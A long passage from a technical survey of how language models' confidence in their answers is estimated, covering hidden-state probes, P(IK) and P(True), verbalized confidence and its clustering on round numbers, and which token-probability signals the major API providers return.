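Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score can rank questions, but it is not a probability. A probe built from 160 trivia questions worked well, and one built from 2,560 worked as well as one built from the full set of more than 48,000. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt urged them to answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong.

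A score computed before the answer exists cannot distinguish a lucky sample from an unlucky one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out how much this matters. If a model answers a question correctly with probability m, and s is the confidence, the expected squared error on a single sampled answer is

$$(s-m)^2 + m(1-m)$$

The second term comes from the randomness of sampling, and no choice of s can reduce it. For a question that the model gets right half the time, a perfect s of 0.5 still has an expected Brier score of 0.25 when scored against single answers. Yang and colleagues therefore score such predictions against m, which they estimate from 100 samples per question.

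Yang and colleagues compared probes with a version of P(True) that asks the model whether it can answer a question, without showing it an answer. Across three open models and seven question sets, the probe had the lower Brier score in all 21 combinations. Part of this advantage came from labelled training data. When they used labelled data to recalibrate P(True) with isotonic regression, the probe had the lower score in only 14 combinations, and in only two of seven for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One of the largest corrections was for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where recalibration reduced the Brier score of P(True) from 0.601 to 0.028. The original score was so high because P(True) was high for questions that the model rarely got right.

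It is harder to predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts when it reasons at length. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers to a mathematical problem would be right. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form that the linear probe could not use. The probes were still good enough to help choose which model should answer each problem. On the MATH problem set, this matched the accuracy of the strongest setting at about 30% of its cost.

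Researchers can also apply a probe after the reasoning has started. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) did this with a reasoning model on MATH and found that hidden states predicted whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. The predictions improved as the model got closer to the answer, as one would expect if much of the outcome depends on steps the model takes after reading the question.

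### How well probes transfer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA and then applied it to other questions, as Kadavath and colleagues had done with P(IK). For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings that a separate OpenAI model produced from the question text. These embeddings contain no information about the tested model's hidden states. The table shows the range of AUROC across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

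| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was usually slightly better on trivia, but the probe performed much better on other factual questions. Both were close to useless on GSM8K. In 2022, P(IK) similarly transferred well from trivia to simple arithmetic but poorly to word problems.

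Other studies use probes that also take in the answer, making them closer to P(True) than to P(IK), and find that transfer is fragile. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested over 2,000 probes on data increasingly different from their training data. It measured how much average answer quality improves as the least confident answers are discarded, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task.

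The sequence likelihood of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. Only one of the 11 trained methods in the comparison beat it on unfamiliar data, and only in the mildest case, by 0.59 to 0.57. That method combined a probe with the sequence likelihood. On long answers, the trained methods fell to around chance outside their training data, but the sequence likelihood did no better. The probe's score dropped less when a language model graded the short answers, so the measured drop depends partly on how researchers define a correct answer.

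When a probe fails to transfer, the hidden states still contain the information it needs. Stacey and colleagues found that a new probe trained on the target data worked well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same for probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their AUROC on three other datasets was 0.39 to 0.66, while probes trained on each of those datasets did much better. The relation between hidden states and correctness evidently changes from one dataset to the next. Training on several datasets together helped a great deal, and for Mistral-7B it raised the AUROC on two unfamiliar datasets by 0.42 and 0.33.

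Labelling some answers from the new task is often more practical. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input in *From Signals to Transfer* and found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful results on familiar data. Larger classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones, probably because they learned more patterns specific to the training data. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes trained on one coding benchmark kept part of their accuracy on another, but training on the target benchmark worked best.

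Fine-tuning a whole language model to judge answers can give better transfer, at least between two sets of factual questions. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU responses from eight models to predict whether each response was right. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as the 0.895 of a model trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that model. As with P(IK) on arithmetic, the ranking carried over without the level of the scores. The level is easier to fix than the ranking, and recalibrating the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

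### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could predict its own success without any special access to its own knowledge. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so estimating how hard a question is in general would be enough to achieve a good AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how difficult a question is in general. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and compared P(IK) on the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly: 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. General difficulty would not make each model score higher on the questions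 it alone got right, so P(IK) must contain some information specific to the model, but the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. Model B predicted its own success better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's success equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. A model's advantage in predicting itself therefore averages about 0.013.

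Xiao and colleagues repeated this kind of test with much larger chat models and found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. Given only the question, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting whether either of them would answer correctly. When the prompt included the answer, Qwen2.5-72B judged both models' answers better than Llama-3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it also scored higher on MMLU. On this evidence, a stronger model is better at checking a model's answers than the model itself is.

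Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict whether that model and the other two would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own states mostly predicted its success no better than another model's states did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts one model's success will usually predict another's too. On questions where one model was right and another wrong, a model's own states had a consistent advantage for factual questions but none for mathematical ones.

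The advantage on facts was small. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, it averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three original models. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that the advantage reflects whether the model has recalled a particular fact. Mathematical success seems to depend more on the problem's structure, which any capable model can represent.

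A probe that beats a classifier on text embeddings has used something in the hidden states, but these results suggest that another model's hidden states might have worked almost as well. Probes can also be checked against simple measures of difficulty. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from given premises. A baseline of four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new data better than any probe applied before the answer.

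*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little information beyond question difficulty across different questions. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain because it is the same for both answers.

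## Verbalized confidence: probabilities stated in numbers or words

Unlike P(True), P(IK) and probes, verbalized confidence requires only the model's text, so anyone who can send a model a question can obtain it.

The stated number is ordinary output text, so a model that writes "Confidence: 90%" also assigns a probability to every other number it could have written there. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, computes these probabilities by applying softmax to only the logits of the tokens 0 to 100.

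Suppose a model is stating its confidence as a percentage, and it assigns probability 0.5 to "90", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "60". The reader sees only the number the model writes, not the alternatives. If it writes "90", the 90% is the stated probability that its answer is correct, while the 0.5 is the probability that it writes "90".

### Ways of asking

The table paraphrases five kinds of prompt. The first four come from Tian and colleagues, whose results belong to the later comparison with token probabilities. The fifth comes from Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

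| Format | Prompt, in paraphrase | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | Give your best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. | The stated number |
| Number in a second turn | Give your best guess. (After the reply:) Give the probability that your guess is correct. | The stated number |
| Several guesses | Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct. | The highest of the stated numbers |
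| Fixed phrases | Give your best guess and describe how likely it is to be correct with one phrase from this list. | A number assigned to the phrase |
| Free hedging | Answer briefly, and use a hedging expression where you are uncertain. | A value for the hedge that a second model finds |

Asking a model for several guesses is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* tested many prompts, models and datasets and found that the reliability of the scores depends strongly on how the model is asked, and that some prompts produce well-calibrated scores.

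Computing an ECE requires converting phrases such as "Likely" to numbers. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. One way was to use a social-media survey in which 123 people interpreted such phrases. The other was to measure how often the model was right when it used each phrase. For example, if 70 of 100 answers marked "Likely" are correct, "Likely" becomes 0.70. Phrases that the model used too rarely for this second method kept their number from the survey.

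The survey reflects how readers understand a phrase, so a model that says "Almost certain" too often will still look overconfident. Using the model's measured accuracy for each phrase instead removes this overconfidence, but this is a form of recalibration, so it needs labelled questions and may not work for a different set of questions.

When a model hedges in its own words, software has to find the hedge before scoring it. Liu and Cohan had a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, extract the hedge from each sentence and standardize it. On 300 samples that they annotated by hand, it found every hedge, and 97% of the hedges it reported were real. Earlier studies scored such sentences by how decisive they sound to people, while Liu and Cohan measured what each hedge means for the model that uses it.

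### The first experiments: GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced verbalized confidence in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Token probabilities measure a model's uncertainty about wording, and they wanted a measure of its uncertainty about claims. They chose arithmetic tasks because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ greatly from a person's, so the model could not express its uncertainty well by imitating human statements of confidence.

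Lin and colleagues' test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, divided into subtasks by the number of digits and the format of the numbers. They sampled 100 questions from each addition and subtraction subtask, about 10,000 in all, and recorded the answers of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They then fine-tuned the model to write a confidence after each answer, using its accuracy on the whole subtask as the target. If GPT-3 got 44% of a subtask's questions right, every answer in that subtask was labeled "44%", whether or not it was correct. In a second version, they replaced the percentages with five words, each standing for a fifth of the range from 0% to 100%.

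These labels are crude because an easy question in a hard subtask gets a target that is too low. Fitting them too closely made the confidences worse at predicting whether individual answers were correct, so Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples.

They tested the model on two kinds of question it had not trained on. "Multiply-divide" questions were somewhat harder than the training questions. "Multi-answer" questions, such as naming any prime number below 208, had several correct answers and were much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training. The table also includes the normalized token probability of the answer, a fine-tuned version of P(True), and a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. The ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

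| Confidence score | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, ECE | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Verbalized, words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

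Verbalized numbers did best on the multi-answer questions, where they were the only measure with a Brier score below 0.25, which is what a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Token probability does poorly on such questions because the model divides its probability among many correct answers. On Multiply-divide, however, verbalized numbers had the worst ECE in the table and a Brier score no better than that of a constant 0.5.

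Lin and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as moderately calibrated on new tasks, which is a fair description of its results on the multi-answer questions. But those results depended on the training labels. When they trained the model on Multiply-divide instead, where few labels were above 50%, the ECE of its verbalized numbers on the multi-answer questions rose to 0.407. The model seemed to write only numbers that had appeared as labels in training.

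They also checked whether the model had only learned which questions look hard. A simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 0.297 on the multi-answer questions, close to the 0.290 of verbalized words. On Multiply-divide it did clearly worse, scoring 0.177 against 0.127 for verbalized words. Surface features therefore explain only part of the result.

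With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something related to its own correctness, and that the examples showed it what to report. Names with no natural order ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") worked very slightly better as confidence labels than words running from "lowest" to "highest".

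### Asking chat models without training them

Chat models can state a confidence when prompted, with no special training. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested how well this worked for GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight datasets covering subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics.

When models were asked simply for an answer and a confidence, most of the values they stated were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. The average AUROC rose only from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right.

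Xiong and colleagues tried four other prompts:

- reasoning step by step before giving the answer and the confidence
- stating a confidence for each reasoning step, which the researchers then multiplied together
- giving several guesses with a probability for each
- judging the answer in a new chat session, on the theory that people find errors more easily in other people's work

No prompt was best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, while asking for the confidence in a new session gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4. Prompts could lower the ECE considerably, but the confidences did not always become more informative. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the errors because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

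Sampling several answers helped more with ranking. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a single stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an AUROC of 0.548, while agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.927. For GPT-4, Xiong and colleagues also weighted each sampled answer by its stated confidence. This raised the AUROC on five of six datasets but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K, so the average stayed at 0.669.

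### A few numbers account for most answers

These were models from 2023 and earlier, but newer ones also tend to give a few high, round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six of them to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

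Models that reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematical problem from three such models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

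An extreme case comes from Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight different values, and it stated exactly 95% more than half the time.

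This clustering limits the choice of cut-offs, because labels with the same stated confidence must be accepted or rejected together. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's labels left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible cut-off rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%. A user who required 98% would therefore have to reject another 16.1% of the labels, even though the first cut-off was only 0.1 percentage points short.

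Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate how people talk about confidence. Dai and Wang changed the scale to see how far habits about numbers were responsible. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of responses were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the allowed numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, models often did not keep to the limits, and as many as 21% of one model's responses fell clearly outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, responses stayed near the top, and the models' confidence became less informative. The number a model gives evidently depends on how common that number is in text as well as on how likely the answer is to be right.

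Dai and Wang found that confidences were slightly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100 for all seven models they compared. They measured how much of the available information about correctness the confidences captured, using a ratio from psychology that is 1 when nothing is lost. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Making the scale even coarser did not help, and a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a scale from 0 to 9 with Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found the clustering just as strong.

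### Weighting digits by their probabilities

The written number discards the probabilities of all the numbers that the model did not write. If the token probabilities are available, a weighted average can recover that information. In a single-digit version that Wang, Luo and colleagues describe, the model picks a digit d from 0 to 9, each digit stands for a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and the score uses the midpoint of that tenth:

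$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\,\frac{d+0.5}{10}$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "9", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "5". The midpoints are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55, so the weighted score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. Greedy decoding would give 0.95. It would also give 0.95 for an answer where the model assigns 0.99 to "9", but that answer's weighted score would be close to 0.95. The weighted score can therefore distinguish answers that have the same stated confidence.

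Lin and colleagues had already used this kind of average in 2022, over GPT-3's five most probable tokens. After fine-tuning, the average lowered the Brier score of verbalized numbers on the multi-answer questions only from 0.220 to 0.215.

Merdjanovska and colleagues apply the idea to percentages with two digits. They average over the possible tens digits and the possible units digits separately and add the results:

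$$s_{\%} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)$$

Here x_1 is the tens digit and x_2 the units digit. The formula is an approximation because the likely units digits depend on the tens digit. Suppose a model would write "95" with probability 0.6 and "80" with probability 0.4. The true average is 89. If the model writes "95", the formula adds the 5 that follows "9" to an average tens value of 86, which makes 91. An exact calculation would need another pass through the model for each possible tens digit, and standard interfaces return probabilities only for the text the model wrote. The error is usually small because the tens digit mostly determines the result.

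The table shows Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification datasets. The accuracy-rejection area summarizes how accurate the remaining labels are as the least confident ones are rejected. Higher is better. Cost is the number of tokens used, relative to asking for the label alone.

| Score | Accuracy-rejection area | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
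| Mean of four sampled numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Digits weighted by probability | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Weighting did about as well as averaging four samples, with a quarter of the computation. The number of distinct confidence values rose from at most 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. On SST-2, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Calibration barely changed, so the weighted scores were about as overconfident as before. The method also needs token probabilities, whereas one of the main attractions of verbalized confidence is that it works without them. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not apply the method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the interface they used did not return token probabilities.

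### Asking for a full distribution

Prompts can also reduce overconfidence without access to token probabilities. A model that lists two competing guesses can give one 70% and the other 40%, which add up to an impossible 110%. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask the model to list every possible answer, reason about them, and assign confidences that add up to 100%. For open questions, where nobody can list every answer, the list includes "None of the above" to cover the remaining probability. The answer with the highest confidence becomes the model's answer.

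They compared this prompt with a request for a single number and a request for two guesses. The closed questions were multiple-choice and came from three sets, two of them medical. The open questions were either general ones that require several facts or medical cases that require a diagnosis. The table shows the ECE.

| Model and questions | Single number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
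| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, closed | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1, closed | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, closed | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

The full distribution had the lowest ECE in every row, and accuracy stayed about the same. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760 for GPT-4.1 on closed questions, but only from 0.658 to 0.670 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. So for the smaller model, the method mostly lowered confidences that had been far too high.

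Further tests suggest that much of this comes from requiring the numbers to add up to 1. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on closed questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When Wang, Ma and Liu dropped the requirement but divided the stated numbers by their sum afterwards, the ECE fell to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make the numbers add up itself. On open questions, however, dividing afterwards ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.674 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.718 under the requirement. Weighing the alternatives while assigning the numbers therefore seems to help with ranking in a way that rescaling alone does not.

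Removing the "none of the above" option raised the ECE of the weaker model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 0.331 to 0.501 on open questions, but raised GPT-4.1's only from 0.100 to 0.126. The method is least suited to questions whose possible answers are hard to foresee, because this option is the only way a model can assign probability to answers it has not generated.

### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

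A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people and still use it consistently. Readers could then learn what the word means when that model writes it, just as we can assign a number to each phrase by measuring how often the answers that use it are correct. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

For each sentence in a response, they sampled further responses to the same question and had another model judge which ones contradicted the sentence. The sentence's internal confidence was the share of sampled responses that did not contradict it. They then averaged the internal confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge, separately for each dataset. If the sentences in which a model writes "I think" have an average internal confidence of 0.7 on trivia questions, then "I think" means 0.7 for that model on trivia.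 Like semantic confidence, internal confidence measures agreement among samples rather than correctness.

Within a dataset, these meanings were fairly stable. When Liu and Cohan used the averages to predict the internal confidence of new sentences from the same dataset, the mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, but only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models, the same word went with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a number fitted to "likely" on easy questions will tend to be too high on hard ones.

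Within a dataset, sentences with different hedges also had similar average internal confidence, even though the internal confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

For most models, whether a sentence has a hedge at all is a more dependable sign of confidence than which hedge it has. Liu and Cohan compared the order of the expressions between datasets, counting the absence of any hedge as one of the expressions. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation was at least 0.68, where 1 means an identical order, so the order seemed more stable than the expressions' values. But when they left out the absence of a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B.

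## What access and computation each signal needs

The signals available to a user depend on how they access the model. A chat window shows only text. A programming interface (API) may also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of token probabilities, for the tokens the model wrote and sometimes for the most likely alternatives at each position. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can read every probability and hidden state, and can train the model further. The table lists the minimum access each signal needs and the computation it adds beyond generating the answer.

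| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, stated with the answer | Text only | A few output tokens |
| Verbalized confidence, stated in a second turn | Text only | One call that rereads the question and answer |
| Semantic confidence or semantic entropy | Repeated sampling | One full answer per sample, plus grouping by meaning |
| Sequence likelihood or geometric mean | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None |
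| Label probability | Probabilities of the top alternatives | None |
| Stated number weighted by digit probabilities | Probabilities of the top alternatives | A few output tokens |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the top alternatives | One call with one output token |
| Likelihood of an answer the user supplies | Scoring of supplied text | One pass over the text, with no output |
| Probe | Hidden states | Less than generating one token |
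| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights | About five passes over the response |
| P(IK) with a value head | Weights to train | One pass over the question |

The last column leaves out one-off costs, such as labelled answers for training a probe or a P(IK) value head.

Researchers call a method "black-box" if it works on a model whose internals are hidden, but they disagree about whether token probabilities qualify. Tao and colleagues introduce token confidence as one of three black-box methods, but mark it as not black-box in their classification of methods. Either label can be right, depending on whether the provider returns token probabilities.

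The probability of the token the model chose is sometimes enough on its own. If the model answers the true-or-false question with "True" at 0.93, "False" has at most 0.07, so P(True), after normalization, lies between 0.93 and 1. A multiple-choice question with four options needs the list of alternatives, because the chosen letter's probability doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other letters. If a letter is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the least likely token listed.

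The computation figures in the table assume a model that answers straight away. Reasoning models first write hidden reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, and OpenAI bills these as output. If a model writes 1,000 hidden tokens and 20 visible ones, ten samples use 10,200 output tokens, while stating a confidence with the answer adds perhaps five tokens. A second call for P(True) may also trigger new reasoning, in which case it uses far more than one token.

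### Sampling in place of probabilities

When an interface returns no probabilities, a user can estimate them from repeated samples. The share of samples that give an answer estimates that answer's probability, as in semantic confidence. To estimate P(True), the user asks the true-or-false question about the same answer several times and takes the share of "True" replies.

These shares vary by chance. As with semantic confidence, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/M) for a true probability p and M samples. For p = 0.8 and ten samples, it is about 0.13. All ten replies will be "True" in about 11% of cases, giving an estimate of 1.0, and six or fewer will be "True" in about 12%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so it falls to about 0.06 with 40 samples and 0.03 with 160.

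Ten samples are especially bad at separating high probabilities. All ten replies will be "True" 60% of the time if P(True) is 0.95, and 90% of the time if it is 0.99. Post-trained models often have a P(True) close to 1, so most sampled scores will tie at 1.0, even where the exact probabilities would rank the answers.

Sampling also makes a signal look worse calibrated than it is. Suppose P(True) is 0.8 for every answer in a set and 80% of the answers are right, so the true ECE is zero. With ten samples per answer, the estimates range from about 0.5 to 1.0, but accuracy is 80% at each value. If each value has its own bin, the expected ECE is about 0.10, all of it from sampling noise. This noise is not always the main problem, however. Tian and colleagues estimated answer probabilities from ten samples and found no meaningful improvement in calibration when they tried 20 for GPT-3.5.

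With reasoning models, sampling measures something that the probabilities of the visible answer would miss. Each sample contains fresh reasoning r, so the share of samples with answer y estimates an average over all the ways the reasoning might go:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The token probabilities of the final answer measure only how likely that answer is given the one line of reasoning the model happened to follow. If half of a model's attempts at a problem lead to "12" and half to "15", the model may still write its conclusion with a token probability of 0.99 every time, even though each answer appears in only about half of the samples.

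### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

As of December 2026, OpenAI's newest models do not return log-probabilities, although its interfaces still have settings for them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its older interface, allows up to 20 alternatives at each position. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents a similar option in the newer one. Whether the settings work depends on the model:

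- **GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol:** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities among the unsupported parameters.
- **GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2:** According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, log-probabilities are available only with reasoning effort set to "none", the default for both models. Any other effort produces an error.
- **The original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano:** Requests for log-probabilities produce an error at every effort.

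GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject the effort setting "none", so users cannot turn off reasoning to get token probabilities, as they could with GPT-5.4. OpenAI still lists older models that do no hidden reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and these are the more natural choice for experiments that need a full set of alternatives.

Even where OpenAI supports returning token probabilities, the feature has not always worked. In a March 2026 developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and all four returned the chosen token's probability. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on every model except GPT-5.1. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. With only the chosen token's probability, researchers can compute a sequence likelihood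 but not a probability-weighted average over the digits of a stated confidence.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and later withdrew them from its Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun failing that day, with a message that the model did not support the feature. In August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt. Neither thread covers Gemini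 4.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route never returns log-probabilities, even when developers request them. Each call returns exactly one response, so drawing ten samples takes ten calls. OpenAI's older interface can return up to 128 responses per call, though OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them.

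Claude models from version 4.7 onward also reject any temperature below 1, which suits sampling for calibration. They fix top-p at 0.99, so the decoder keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 0.99. This has little effect on most answers, but it matters when estimating P(True). If "True" has a probability of 0.99 or more, the decoder discards "False", which then never appears in the samples.

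### Open-weight models

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can use every signal in the table, because they can compute the whole probability distribution at each position, read the hidden states, apply dropout and train the weights. They also control the sampling settings and can keep the same version of the model for as long as they need it.

With an open-weight model, researchers can score text that the model did not write. One pass over a question and answer gives the probability of every token in both, so they can compare several candidate answers to a question or score one answer after different prompts. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, so a user cannot supply the answer "Canberra" and get its probability.

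The software that serves the model may still need the right settings to return token probabilities. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion of a Hugging Face program for serving models, the program returns log-probabilities for output tokens on request, but returns them for prompt tokens only if the server was started with an extra option. It normally returns a chosen number of top alternatives rather than the full set of logits. A researcher who needs the full distribution can run the model directly.

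Because of this difference in access, most experiments on probes and token probabilities use open models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer. Their results may not hold for the largest closed models, and outside researchers usually can't check whether they do.

### Reasons for withholding probabilities

One reason to be cautious about exposing token probabilities is that they reveal information about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used probabilities returned by ordinary API queries to recover the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. This layer turns the last hidden state into logits, so the logits contain traces of its structure. The attack did not recover the rest of the network. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

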